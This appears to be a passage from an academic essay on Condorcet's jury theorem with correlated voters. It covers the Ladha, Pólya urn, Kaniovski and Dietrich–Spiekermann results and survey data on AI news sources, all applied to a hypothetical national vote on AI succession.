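This also holds for equally competent voters who are not interchangeable. Ladha's bound is the square of this one. Infallibility is ruled out by a correlation above about 0.19 when competence is 0.62, and by one above 0.02 when competence is 0.51. Meeting the condition does not guarantee infallibility, however. The running example meets it, with a correlation of 0.11, and the majority is still wrong one time in five. Peleg and Zamir prove that, unless competence is perfect, for every combination of average competence and variance that satisfies their condition, there is an electorate with those values whose majority does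 not become infallible.

### Errors that spread from voter to voter

Ladha's 1995 paper examined three patterns of dependence, based on the normal, hypergeometric and Pólya distributions. The last two describe draws from an urn, and Pivato treats them as simple models of contagion between opinions.

An example of the hypergeometric case has 100 voters and an urn with 62 white balls and 38 black ones. Each voter draws a ball, keeps it, and votes correctly if it is white. Each white ball drawn leaves fewer for the other voters, so the votes are slightly negatively correlated. Once everyone has drawn, exactly 62 voters are right. Pivato reports that Condorcet's conclusion holds in this model.

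In the Pólya model, each correct vote makes later votes more likely to be correct. An urn starts with five white balls and three black ones. Each voter draws a ball, votes correctly if it is white and incorrectly if it is black, and returns it with another ball of the same colour. The first voter is right with probability 5/8, or 0.625. If that voter is right, the urn then holds six white balls and three black ones, so the next voter is right with probability 0.667. Before the first draw, every voter has a competence of 0.625 and every pair of votes has a correlation of 1/9, so these voters closely resemble those in the running example.

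The first few draws have a lasting effect. As the urn fills up, the share of white balls settles at a value that is above one half with probability 99/128, or about 0.77. A majority vote in a large group is therefore more reliable than a single voter, but adding voters cannot raise its reliability above about 0.77.

The Pólya voters are also interchangeable, even though each one influences those who come later. A correct vote followed by a wrong one has probability 5/8 × 3/9, and the reverse order has the same probability, 3/8 × 5/9. By de Finetti's theorem, voters who never met but shared evidence of varying quality could produce votes with the same probabilities. So no one could tell from the votes on AI succession alone whether people had relied on a common source or passed opinions from one to another, and the majority's reliability could have the same upper limit in both cases.

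### Why the average correlation does not determine accuracy

Voters' competence and average correlation together determine how much the share of correct votes varies, but not how often the majority is wrong. Braha and de Aguiar credit Serguei Kaniovski with showing in 2010 that electorates with the same competence and pairwise correlations can have majorities of very different accuracy. Kaniovski also calculated the highest and lowest accuracy possible for a given level of competence and correlation.

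In all four of the following electorates, average competence is 0.62 and the correlation is 0.11. The figures in the left-hand column are rounded:

| How competence varies with the circumstances | A very large majority is right with probability |
|---|---|
| 0.82 with probability 0.40, otherwise 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 0.78 or 0.46, equally probable | 0.50 |
| 0.7 with probability 0.8, otherwise 0.3 | 0.80 |
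| 1 with probability 0.15, otherwise 0.55 | 1 |

The third row is the running example. In the first row, voters usually do slightly worse than a coin toss, which is enough to make the majority wrong in a huge electorate. This electorate comes close to the 0.36 in Ladha's guarantee, so pairwise correlations alone couldn't establish a much better figure. In the last row, bad circumstances make the voters much less competent but never mislead most of them.

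The difficulty already arises with three voters. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which examines trading predictions by three language models, points out that the accuracy of their majority also depends on how often all three are right, which pairwise figures don't determine. In the running example, two given voters are both right with probability 0.41 and three with probability 0.28, so a majority of three is right with probability 0.67. If the probability for three were different, the majority's accuracy would change even with the same pairwise figures.

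Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, close the gap by assuming that no dependence exists beyond the pairwise correlations. By their formula, the majority of three jurors with a competence of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.4 is right with probability 0.590, slightly worse than one juror. They then let jurors learn over time while growing more alike. With their baseline figures, juries of three or five end up less reliable than a single person who learns alone, while juries of seven or more can do better.

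In their model, the correlation cannot exceed 2/(*n* − 1), because otherwise some outcomes would have negative probabilities. Votes in a very large jury are therefore almost independent, and Kaniovski and Zaigraev consider the model better suited to committees than to electorates. The cap must come from ruling out dependence beyond pairs, though they attribute it mainly to the assumption that jurors are interchangeable. The voters in the running example are interchangeable too, and their correlation remains 0.11 in an electorate of any size. So the cap is no reason to think that the votes of a hundred million people would be nearly independent.

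### What the effective number of voters measures

Researchers often summarise correlation as an *effective number* of voters. This is the number of independent voters whose correct share would vary just as much. Setting the two variances equal gives

> effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*)

As the electorate grows, the effective number approaches 1/*c*. In the running example, this limit is about nine, even with a hundred million voters. *Odds Law* gives the example of a thousand-member committee with a correlation of 0.1, whose vote share varies about as much as that of ten independent members.

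The effective number measures the variance of the correct share, which does not determine how likely the majority is to be right. All four electorates in the last table have the same effective number, but their majorities are right with probabilities ranging from 0.40 to 1. The hundred million therefore need not be as reliable as nine independent voters with a competence of 0.62, whose majority is right with probability 0.774. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the effective number to approximate accuracy by assuming that the number of correct votes follows a bell curve. For the running example, the approximation gives 0.773, which happens to be close to the true value of 0.8.

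Estimating the effective number also requires many questions with known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used such questions to test nine AI systems that evaluate text, and found that the nine together were equivalent to only about 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent judges would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02 percent of such items. A single ballot on AI succession would produce only one vote share, which wouldn't show how much that share would have varied under different circumstances. An estimate of *c* would therefore have to come from other questions, which would raise the reference class problem again.

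### When correlation fades as the electorate grows

The jury theorem can tolerate correlation between votes if it becomes weak enough in large electorates. Peleg and Zamir show that the probability of a correct majority approaches one if average competence exceeds one half and the variance of the share of correct votes shrinks faster than the square of the gap between average competence and one half. Pivato proves a similar theorem for many voting rules, including rules for choosing among more than two options. It allows correlated errors if the average covariance between different voters approaches zero as the electorate grows.

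This could happen if people influenced only those around them. Suppose a hundred million voters belong to groups of about 150 acquaintances. Each group relies on its own evidence, which is misleading in one case in five, independently of the other groups' evidence. Within a group, the correlation between votes is again 0.11. But two random voters almost never belong to the same group, so the average correlation is less than one in a million. The effective number of independent votes is close to six million, and the majority is almost certain to be right.

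Pivato extends this reasoning to social networks in which voters are correlated only with their direct contacts. The theorem applies if the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the electorate, even if some people have an enormous number of contacts. It also holds when voters discuss the question, provided that no individual has too much influence on the discussion. In simulations by Braha and de Aguiar, networks dominated by a few highly connected people produced stronger correlations and less accurate majorities than networks in which people interacted mainly with their neighbours.

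A national news source works differently. If it reaches a fixed share *s* of all voters, two voters picked at random both follow it with probability *s*², regardless of the size of the electorate. The covariance between its followers therefore adds a constant amount to the average. In an electorate of a thousand, a source that reaches 40 percent connects each follower with about 400 other people. In an electorate of a hundred million it connects them with 40 million. (Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, converts the influence of a single opinion leader into covariance and correlation, which allows results like these to be applied to voters who follow one adviser.)

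Suppose 40 percent of voters rely on the shared evidence of the running example, and the others have evidence of their own that makes each of them right with probability 0.62, independently of everyone else. The average correlation is then only about 0.017, less than half of Ladha's bound, so the majority of a very large electorate is certain to be more likely to be right than a single voter. But when the shared evidence is misleading, which happens one time in five, the share of correct votes is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.62, or about 49 percent, and the majority is wrong. An electorate can therefore meet Ladha's condition and still be wrong as often as it would be if everyone relied on the shared evidence.

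If the same source reached only 30 percent of voters, about 52 percent of all voters would still vote correctly when it misled its followers, and the majority in a large enough electorate would always be right. The average covariance would not vanish in this case either. Pivato's condition is sufficient for an infallible majority, and Ladha's is sufficient for a majority that does better than one voter, but neither is necessary.

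The assumption that the average covariance between votes vanishes is a bold one for AI succession. It implies that the share of correct votes would always be close to voters' average competence, so no leading newspaper, expert statement or widely used AI system could noticeably shift the national result. Anyone who believes the campaign could change the result by several percentage points cannot also assume that the average covariance is close to zero.

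### Why competence is still an assumption

Ladha's theorem limits the correlation between votes, but low correlation helps only if voters are competent. Correlation would be an advantage for incompetent voters. In a very large electorate with an average competence of 0.45, the majority is almost certainly wrong if members vote independently, but it is right with probability 0.45 if they all vote alike.

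The theorems for correlated voters assume rather than prove that competence exceeds one half. Ladha's guarantee requires this of the average voter. For a yes-or-no question, Pivato's theorem requires every voter to be more likely right than wrong by some fixed margin, whichever answer is correct. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) also says that theorems allowing correlation need both a limit on it and a competence condition.

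Competence may also depend on the size of the electorate. Braha and de Aguiar model uninformed voters who repeatedly meet one another and a few committed leaders, some right and some wrong. A voter usually adopts the view of the person they meet but sometimes takes the opposite one. If the number of leaders is fixed and voters have any lasting tendency to take the opposite view, both individual competence and the majority's reliability approach one half as the electorate grows.

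Both competence and correlation depend on what we hold fixed. Edelman (2002), in *On Legal Interpretations of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, complains that writers on the theorem rarely say what a voter's probability of being right refers to. Ladha's 1992 paper was the only exception Edelman found, and it offered just one interpretation. Holding the shared evidence fixed satisfies Ladha's bound on *c*, since it lowers the correlation in the running example from 0.11 to zero, but then we can no longer assume that voters are competent. Dietrich's conflict between independence and competence therefore remains when we require only weak correlation instead of independence.

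Peleg and Zamir describe how a mostly misinformed electorate could still succeed. Suppose a minority of voters receive independent information that is more often right than wrong, while everyone else always receives the wrong signal. If everyone follows their information, the majority can fail. If the misinformed voters toss coins instead, their errors cancel and the informed minority decides the result. With 10 percent of voters right 60 percent of the time and the rest tossing coins, average competence is 0.51, which makes a correct majority nearly certain in a huge electorate because the votes are independent. But the misinformed voters would first have to know that they were misinformed, and on AI succession neither side can tell.

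## What do Dietrich and Spiekermann put in place of the two premises?

Ladha and later authors relaxed the independence premise but still needed voters to be competent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) change both premises in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*. They keep the one form of independence that is plausible for real voters and look for a competence premise that is plausible alongside it. They summarise the resulting theorem as "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups".

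### Independence given the decision problem

Their *New Independence* premise is that, given any decision problem, learning that some voters are right does not change the probability that another is right. It holds the state and all common causes fixed, as does the independence that Dietrich defended for a single fixed problem.

Dietrich and Spiekermann describe three unusual cases in which the premise still fails. One is copying, where one person's vote directly influences another's. Another is a state that the votes help bring about. For example, if AI succession would go well only with broad public support, there would be no correct answer for voters to find before they voted.

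In the remaining case, one expert's mistake makes another's success more likely, even though their judgments have no common cause. Suppose two parties will form a coalition only if the members of both want one. One expert studies the first party and another studies the second. We know that no coalition will form, and we learn that the first expert predicts one. The first party is then probably willing, so the second party is probably not, and the second expert will probably be right.

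Employees of two AI companies could be in the same position if succession would go well only when both companies' systems were safe. This would hardly matter in a national vote, because thousands of people would know something about each company. The safety of its systems would then influence many votes and would belong to the problem we hold fixed.

### Why average competence is not enough

Independence given the problem and competence on average do not together guarantee that larger groups do better. Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate this with voters who are only slightly incompetent on difficult problems. In their example, half of all problems are easy and half are difficult, and each voter's competence is 0.99 on the easy ones and 0.49 on the difficult ones. A single voter is therefore right with probability 0.74.

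On a difficult problem, one voter is barely worse than a coin. But a large electorate turns this slight disadvantage into an almost certain mistake:

| Number of voters | Majority right on difficult problems | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.485 | 0.742 |
| 101 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| 1,001 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| 10,001 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.50 |

Three voters do slightly better than one because they almost never miss an easy problem. Beyond three voters, the group has almost nothing left to gain on easy problems, and each additional pair makes it worse on difficult ones, so a government would do better to ask one such adviser than ten thousand.

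New Independence holds in this example. The usual competence premise, that voters are more likely to be right than wrong whichever answer is correct, also holds as long as difficulty is not too closely connected with one of the answers. The example therefore requires a competence premise that accounts for how competence varies from problem to problem.

### Competence that is more often high than low

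Under *New Competence*, all voters have the same competence on any given problem. This problem-specific competence must be at least as likely to be 0.51 as 0.49, at least as likely to be 0.7 as 0.3, and so on for every pair of values equally far from one half. (If competence can take a continuous range of values, the comparison applies to probability densities.)

The warning example violates this premise because a competence of 0.49 has probability one half and 0.51 has probability zero. Dietrich and Spiekermann consider the example artificial because it allows only two competence values, which are not symmetric around one half. They expect more realistic distributions, in which competence can take many values, to satisfy the premise.

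New Competence implies that average competence is at least one half and that easy problems are at least as probable as difficult ones. But these two conditions alone do not guarantee that a large group does better than a single voter. If 60 percent of problems were easy, with a competence of 0.95, and 40 percent were difficult, with a competence of 0.4, a single voter would be right with probability 0.73, while the majority of a very large group would be right with probability of only about 0.6.

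The *New Jury Theorem* can now be stated:

> If New Independence and New Competence hold, the probability of a correct majority increases with the (odd) number of voters. It converges to the probability that the problem is easy, plus half the probability that the problem is on the boundary between easy and difficult.

On a boundary problem, competence is exactly one half, so the majority is no better than a coin toss however many people vote. Suppose the evidence on AI succession points the right way with probability 0.7, misleads with probability 0.2, and otherwise leaves each voter with a one-half chance of being right. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is right then approaches 0.7 + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.75. This limit can reach 1 only if the problem is certain to be easy.

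The limit follows from the law of large numbers, applied to each problem separately. The steady increase needs a counting argument. Adding two voters to a group of *n* changes the result only if the group was divided by a single vote and both newcomers vote against its majority. They can correct a narrow mistake or overturn a narrow success. If competence on the problem is *p*, the difference between the probabilities of these two events is

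> (2*p* − 1) × *C* × (*p*(1 − *p*))ᵏ

Here *k* is (*n* + 1)/2, the size of a one-vote majority, and *C* is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. With a competence of 0.7, going from three voters to five raises the probability of a correct majority by 0.4 × 3 × 0.21² ≈ 0.053, from 0.784 to 0.837.

If competence is 0.3 instead, the formula gives the same number with a minus sign, so the improvement on a problem with competence 0.7 is as large as the deterioration on one with competence 0.3, at every group size. New Competence ensures that improvements are at least as probable as the matching deteriorations, so the overall probability cannot fall. It stays constant only in degenerate cases, such as when high and low competence are equally probable.

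### How the running example fares

The shared evidence is the only common cause in the running example, so New Independence holds once we fix the evidence and the correct answer. Competence is 0.7 with probability 0.8 and 0.3 with probability 0.2, so New Competence holds too. Going from three voters to five raises the majority's reliability by 0.053 on easy problems and lowers it by 0.053 on difficult ones. The net gain is 0.6 × 0.053, or about 0.032, which takes overall reliability from 0.670 to 0.702. As more voters are added, reliability approaches 0.8, the same limit as in Dietrich and List's model of shared evidence.

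The example satisfies New Competence partly because voters follow misleading evidence exactly as often as they follow good evidence. Suppose misleading evidence is a little less convincing, so that competence on difficult problems is 0.4. A single voter's probability of being right rises from 0.62 to 0.64, but New Competence fails, because a competence of 0.4 is more probable than a competence of 0.6. Reliability peaks at about 0.818 with 31 voters and then declines toward 0.8, because small groups sometimes get a difficult problem right by luck and large electorates almost never do. The decline is small, but it shows that a plausible change to the figures can remove the guarantee that larger groups do better.

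Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude from their theorem that, under the new premises, the size of the electorate matters but so do discussion and education, because they can make high competence more probable. A government could make an electorate almost infallible just by enlarging it if Condorcet's premises held.

For a national electorate, however, better education raises the limit only if it lifts competence from below one half to above it on some problems. It could do this by teaching people to recognise a common kind of misleading evidence, such as an AI system's fluent description of feelings it may not have. In a very large vote, raising competence from 0.3 to 0.45 on a difficult problem would achieve almost nothing, while raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 could reverse the result.

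### Voters whom an observer cannot tell apart

Someone who does not know the common causes of the votes can still use a version of the theorem, as long as they regard the voters as interchangeable in Ladha's sense. Dietrich and Spiekermann replace the decision problem with *q*, the random competence in de Finetti's theorem. In a very large electorate, *q* is the share of voters who are right. Suppose *q* is at least as likely to be above one half by any given amount as it is to be below one half by that amount. Then larger groups are again more reliable, and as the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that *q* exceeds one half plus half the probability that *q* equals one half.

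Ladha assumed that *q* follows one of three kinds of distribution. It could be symmetric with a single peak above one half, lie entirely above one half, or follow a beta distribution (as in the Pólya urn model) with a mean above one half. All three satisfy the new condition, but so do many other distributions. The running example is one of these others, since its two values are not equally probable and one value is below one half.

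The new theorem's conclusion is also more general because it compares groups of every size, while Ladha showed only that a majority is more reliable than a single voter. Dietrich and Spiekermann also correct a small error, since a majority cannot be strictly better than one voter if *q* is certain to be 1.

### What the companion paper adds about causes

In *Independent Opinions?*, which appeared in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 2013, Dietrich and Spiekermann ask what has to be true of the causes of people's opinions for different kinds of independence to hold. They represent these causes in a network of arrows and assume that, given its direct causes, each factor is independent of everything it does not itself affect. If no opinion influences another, independence holds under the following conditions:

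| What we hold fixed | When people's opinions are independent |
|---|---|
| Nothing | If the opinions have no common causes |
| The state | If the state is their only common cause |
| All common causes | Always |
| All common causes and the state | Unless the opinions, or private causes of different opinions, jointly affect the state |

Holding only the common causes fixed always makes people's *opinions* independent, but a jury theorem needs *whether they are right* to be independent. The first can hold without the second when the state is not itself a cause of the opinions, as when part of it lies in the future.

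In the running example, suppose "yes" and "no" are equally probable beforehand and we learn only that the shared evidence points to "yes". Each voter then votes "yes" with probability 0.7, independently of the others. Most voters will therefore probably be right together if "yes" is correct, which has probability 0.8, and wrong together otherwise. Two given voters are both right with probability 0.41, compared with 0.38 if their correctness were independent. Fixing the state as well as the evidence removes this remaining correlation, which is why a decision problem must include the state.

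The paper also contains a simpler jury theorem for the Easy/Hard Dichotomy, in which competence is *p* on easy problems and 1 − *p* on hard ones. Reliability again converges to the probability that the problem is easy. It rises with the number of voters if easy problems are more probable than hard ones and falls if they are less so. Dietrich and Spiekermann warn that this result is fragile because larger groups may do worse, even if most problems are easy, when the two competence values are at different distances from one half.

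### Does the new theorem resolve the conflict for a single vote?

Dietrich originally objected that supporters of Condorcet's theorem used one kind of probability to defend independence and another to defend competence. Someone can accept both new premises without changing what "probability" means, because both concern a problem drawn at random. New Independence describes the votes once the problem is given, and New Competence describes how often the problem is easy.

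The drawback is that the conclusion also concerns a problem drawn at random. The theorem's figure of 0.8 comes from averaging over easy and difficult problems, and the theorem does not show which kind voters on AI succession would face.

To apply the theorem, we still have to say where the probabilities come from. They could come from a class of similar problems, which brings back the reference class problem, or from an observer's degrees of belief. The handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* replies to critics by saying that accepting a competence premise only requires establishing some inequalities, not knowing exact values. This helps a supporter of the vote, who need not know whether the evidence points the right way with probability 0.6 or 0.9, but people would dispute the inequalities themselves.

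An observer who distrusts the public debate and puts the probability of good evidence at 0.4 would reject New Competence. For this observer, a single voter is right with probability 0.46 and the majority in a very large electorate is right with probability 0.4, so a bigger turnout makes the result less likely to be right. Two citizens could therefore accept the mathematics and still disagree about whether it supports a national vote.

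The inequalities can also depend on what the observer already thinks about succession. Consider again voters who choose "no" with probability 0.95 when the evidence is inconclusive. On such problems their competence is 0.95 if "no" is correct and 0.05 if "yes" is. If competence takes neither value on any other problem, and inconclusive evidence is equally probable whichever answer is correct, New Competence requires that "no" be at least as probable as "yes" in advance. An observer who leans towards "yes" therefore cannot accept the premise. (Larger groups might still do better, since the premise is sufficient but not necessary.)

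If we know nothing about the voters' competence and treat every possible level as equally probable, we satisfy New Competence, but a majority of any size is then right with probability only one half.

### Equal competence and sincere voting

New Competence also requires all voters to be equally competent on each problem. Without this requirement, adding people can make a group less reliable, as the encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* points out. Suppose one person reads the shared evidence correctly with probability 0.9 and two others do so with probability 0.6. The first person alone is right with probability 0.74, but the majority of the three is right with probability only about 0.675. Adding enough people like the other two would make the group more reliable than the first person alone, since its reliability would approach 0.8.

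The entry describes two ways to defend larger groups despite such differences. One is to compare groups drawn at random from the population, so that a larger group isn't simply the best voters plus weaker ones. The other is to point out that we don't know who the better voters are. Someone without a university degree may judge AI succession as well as someone with one, and excluding people based on an unreliable indicator could lower the group's competence.

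The assumption of equal competence also rules out the earlier electorate with three schools of thought, because the schools differ in competence whenever the evidence misleads only some of them. The main theorem therefore does not apply to that electorate.

The version for interchangeable voters can help, provided that the observer cannot tell who belongs to which school. If each school's evidence is misleading independently of the others', *q* is the average competence across the schools:

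| Schools with misleading evidence | Probability | Value of *q* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.512 | 0.70 |
| One | 0.384 | 0.57 |
| Two | 0.096 | 0.43 |
| All three | 0.008 | 0.30 |

Each value above one half is more probable than the value equally far below it, so larger groups are more reliable. As before, their reliability approaches 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

Competence may also depend on the size of the group. According to the entry, members of a very large group may feel less responsible and make less effort. A national electorate could tolerate some of this, because slightly less careful reading would not change the limit of 0.8 in the running example. But if inattentive voters became easier to frighten or manipulate, their competence might fall below one half on problems that careful voters find easy.

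Finally, Dietrich and Spiekermann assume that people vote for the answer they believe to be correct. This may be irrational even for people who care only about reaching the correct decision. In the handbook chapter's example, one of eleven jurors has private information that suggests guilt. The juror's vote matters only if the other ten are evenly divided. In that case the evidence is almost balanced, so the juror votes to acquit. If all eleven reason this way, they acquit a defendant whom each believes to be guilty. But the reasoning loses its force if voters also care, even slightly, about voting sincerely. In a national vote this concern would normally prevail, because a single vote is so unlikely to decide the result.

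### How later authors have responded

Much of the later criticism concerns voter competence in jury theorems generally. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* takes a Bayesian approach and concludes that, for independent voters, Condorcet's conclusion is highly unlikely a priori unless there is particular evidence of competence. It recommends giving more weight to the votes of more competent people, which makes Condorcet's conclusion almost certain if the weights are good enough. This criticism gives a reason to doubt New Competence, though it does not refute Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem, which already allows for difficult problems. The reply that people would notice and reverse systematic errors is weak for AI succession, because voters get no feedback. The proposed remedy is weak for the same reason, since without feedback nobody could tell which voters deserve more weight.

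Braha and de Aguiar accept the main lesson of the two 2013 papers, which in their summary is that a larger electorate is no more reliable than the few imperfect sources it shares. Their own model of uninformed voters and committed leaders gives a less favourable picture of discussion. As long as conversations leave individuals more likely right than wrong, a majority in a finite electorate is still more reliable than a randomly chosen voter, but it can be less reliable than if voters had listened only to the leaders. People in this model copy or oppose each other's views without exchanging reasons, so it describes the spread of opinion about AI better than it describes a debate about the evidence. It does show that the benefits of discussion depend on what people do when they talk.

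Other work extends jury theorems beyond yes-or-no questions, a task Dietrich and Spiekermann had left for the future. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) examine judgments that can take many values, such as estimates of a quantity. They cite the statistician Francis Galton's 1907 report on about 800 people who guessed the weight of an ox at a fair. The median, or middle, guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. Dietrich and List find that taking the median performs reasonably well overall, partly because a few absurd guesses barely affect it. On AI succession, one could ask people how probable it is that the successors would be conscious and take the median answer. But the median does not protect against a source that pushes most people's estimates in the same direction.

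### Majority rule without infallibility

In the handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that even without near-certainty, majority rule has strong support from the fact that larger groups are more reliable. The claim of infallibility, they say, misled some people into believing that huge electorates are always right, and others into rejecting jury theorems altogether because huge electorates plainly aren't. The new theorem gives a reason to consult many people instead of a few, even though large groups can be wrong.

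This is a useful argument against leaving the decision on AI succession to a few people who know no more than everyone else. In the running example, one such person would be right with probability 0.62, a committee of five with probability 0.70 and the nation with probability 0.8.

But the theorem compares groups of different sizes that face the same problem with the same competence. Without a vote, leaders of AI companies or governments would most likely decide the matter, and they may have evidence that the public lacks. Suppose a board of nine reads evidence no better than ordinary voters do, but its evidence supports the right choice with probability 0.9. The board's majority is then right with probability about 0.82, slightly higher than for a majority of a hundred million voters with the public evidence. If the board's interests distort its judgment, or if it publishes what it knows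 before the vote, the voters' majority could easily be right more often than the board's.

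## How far do people's views about AI come from the same sources?

The running example assumes that every voter draws on the same evidence, which exaggerates how much evidence real voters share. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how much people's sources on AI overlap. But people can share sources or hold similar opinions without making correlated errors, and only correlated errors violate Condorcet's independence premise.

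### Shared sources, similar opinions and correlated errors

If millions of people watch the same televised debate on AI succession, but each has a 0.7 probability of being right however the debate goes, the debate creates no correlation between their errors. Similar opinions don't imply correlated errors either. Almost everyone believes that Paris is the capital of France because almost everyone is very likely to get this right, and learning that one person is right doesn't change the probability that the next person is.

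People who often disagree can also make correlated errors. In the running example, two voters picked at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Independent voters with the same competence of 0.62 would disagree only slightly more often, with probability 0.47.

Disagreement in a poll therefore doesn't show that people's errors are independent. Neither a single poll nor a single ballot is enough to measure how correlated those errors are.

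### Where people get their news about AI

Pew Research Center's *Americans’ main sources of information on various topics are diverse* reports a March 2026 survey of US adults on eleven topics. On the topic closest to AI, federal regulation of technology and media companies, 44 percent relied mainly on the news media, 19 percent on social media and 10 percent on government sources. Another 17 percent got no information about it. Both this share and the share relying on social media were larger than on any other topic.

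The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report (2026), which surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, found that social media and video networks had overtaken television news and news organisations' own websites and apps as the most widely used way to get news. They reach 54 percent of audiences, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Gallup also found 54 percent for social media in the United States, compared with 44 percent for news websites or apps and 28 percent for network television.

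Few people get news from AI chatbots. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use at 10 percent, up from 7 percent a year earlier, and only 1 percent of people call AI their main source. In Gallup polling from May 2026, which Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026) describes, 57 percent of US adults did not use AI for news at all. (Many more people ask chatbots for information of other kinds.)

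These categories are too broad to show how much people's evidence overlaps. Two people who get news from YouTube may watch entirely different channels. Press Gazette reports that 24 percent of people get news from YouTube. Even if they all watched the same programme, the probability that two randomly chosen people had both seen it would be only about 6 percent.

On the other hand, different outlets can carry the same information. Suppose ten outlets each reach a different tenth of the voters, and nine of them report the same announcement by an AI company. Two random voters use the same outlet with probability 0.1, but both encounter the announcement with probability 0.81. Voters' views can therefore have a powerful common cause even when their media are fragmented.

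Older research suggests that AI companies have been a shared influence on people's views about AI. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined 760 articles about AI that six British news outlets published in 2018. About a third of the sources in those articles came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and nearly 60 percent of them were about the industry's products, announcements or initiatives. The study predates ChatGPT by four years, so the proportions may be different now.

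Many people distrust these sources. Trust in news has fallen to 37 percent worldwide, and the University of Oxford notes that it fell in 29 of the 48 markets in the Digital News Report. *Public opinion on AI safety*, which summarises surveys from 2021 and 2023, found that only 23 percent of US adults trusted AI companies.

But people who distrust a source can still depend on it. Someone who believes the opposite of whatever an AI company claims still depends on what it claims. Trust also varies with knowledge. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, found that Americans who scored low on a test of AI knowledge were more likely to rely on the companies for guidance on how to develop AI. The voters who know the least about AI may therefore be the most likely to be misled if the companies are wrong.

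### How opinions about AI have moved

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. Forty percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and far fewer expected a positive one. About two thirds thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 percent thought it was advancing too slowly.

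We can't infer from these answers how people would vote on AI succession. A person could expect AI to do harm over the next two decades and still hope that a worthy successor will eventually take over, or could welcome AI as a tool but reject the idea of being replaced by it.

Changes in opinion are better evidence of common causes than a single poll is. If people changed their minds for unrelated private reasons, most of the changes would cancel out in a national sample. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports results from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which collected 3,500 responses from US adults in 2021 and 2023. Over that period, which included the release of ChatGPT, Americans came to expect more harm from AI and became more concerned about the welfare of AI systems. Something that reached much of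 the country must have changed their views.

Strong common causes can also leave a national figure almost unchanged. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up only slightly from 62 percent in 2024. But the share rose by 20 points to 74 percent among Democrats and fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans. The change from a Democratic to a Republican president in between probably moved the two parties in opposite directions. Votes on AI succession could likewise be strongly correlated within each party even if the national result hardly changed.

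It is harder to show that the news itself shapes opinion. In the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, people's worries about data security and surveillance matched the themes they remembered from news stories. The news may have caused these worries, or people may have remembered stories about things that already worried them.

### How shared information makes judgments alike

Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, offer a mathematical explanation of why experts agree. Their model concerns numerical estimates. Every judge sees the same *cues*, which are pieces of information such as medical tests or past stock prices. Each judge gives every cue a weight, and the weights add up to 1:

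> estimate = weight₁ × cue₁ + weight₂ × cue₂ + … + private error

The correlation between two judges' estimates depends on the number of cues, how strongly the cues correlate with one another, how unequally each judge weights them, how similar the two judges' weights are, and how large the judges' private errors are.

Suppose two people estimate how capable AI systems will be in ten years using two cues, test results and researchers' statements. One gives a weight of two thirds to test results and one third to researchers' statements, and the other does the reverse. If neither makes private errors and the cues vary equally, their estimates have a correlation of 0.8 even if the cues are unrelated. If the cues have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because researchers base their statements partly on the test results, the correlation between the estimates rises to 0.93. With the cues correlated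 at 0.5, the estimates would still have a correlation of 0.5 if one person used only test results and the other used only researchers' statements.

Broomell and Budescu find that, under most conditions, agreement between judges depends more on how correlated their cues are than on how similarly they weight those cues. People who think very differently can therefore reach similar conclusions if their information is related.

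To test the model, Broomell and Budescu asked 16 self-described baseball experts to judge how valuable various players were, using only the statistics provided. The experts formed four groups, which received different sets of statistics:

| Number of cues | Correlation between cues | Predicted correlation between judges | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
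| 5 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The model correctly predicted the order of the four groups, though this is a small test with few experts. In the second and third rows, the judges with the less correlated cues agreed more, so correlation between the cues is not the only influence on agreement. Broomell and Budescu also cite earlier studies that found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between experts in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling.

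These are correlations between *opinions*, and opinions can be correlated simply because they are accurate. Two perfect forecasters would always agree and never make an error. To separate the two effects, Broomell and Budescu calculate the correlation that remains once the true value is held fixed. If two judges' estimates have a correlation of *r* with each other, and each has a correlation of *v* with the truth, the remaining correlation is

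> (*r* − *v*²) / (1 − *v*²)

If *r* is 0.8 and *v* is 0.6, the result is about 0.69, so most of the agreement comes from something other than accuracy. If *v* were about 0.89, the result would be zero, and accuracy alone would explain the same agreement. The calculation has the same purpose as Dietrich's premise (IND), which requires votes to be independent once the correct answer is fixed. Because nobody knows *v* for views about AI succession, opinion polls cannot measure correlated errors in those views.

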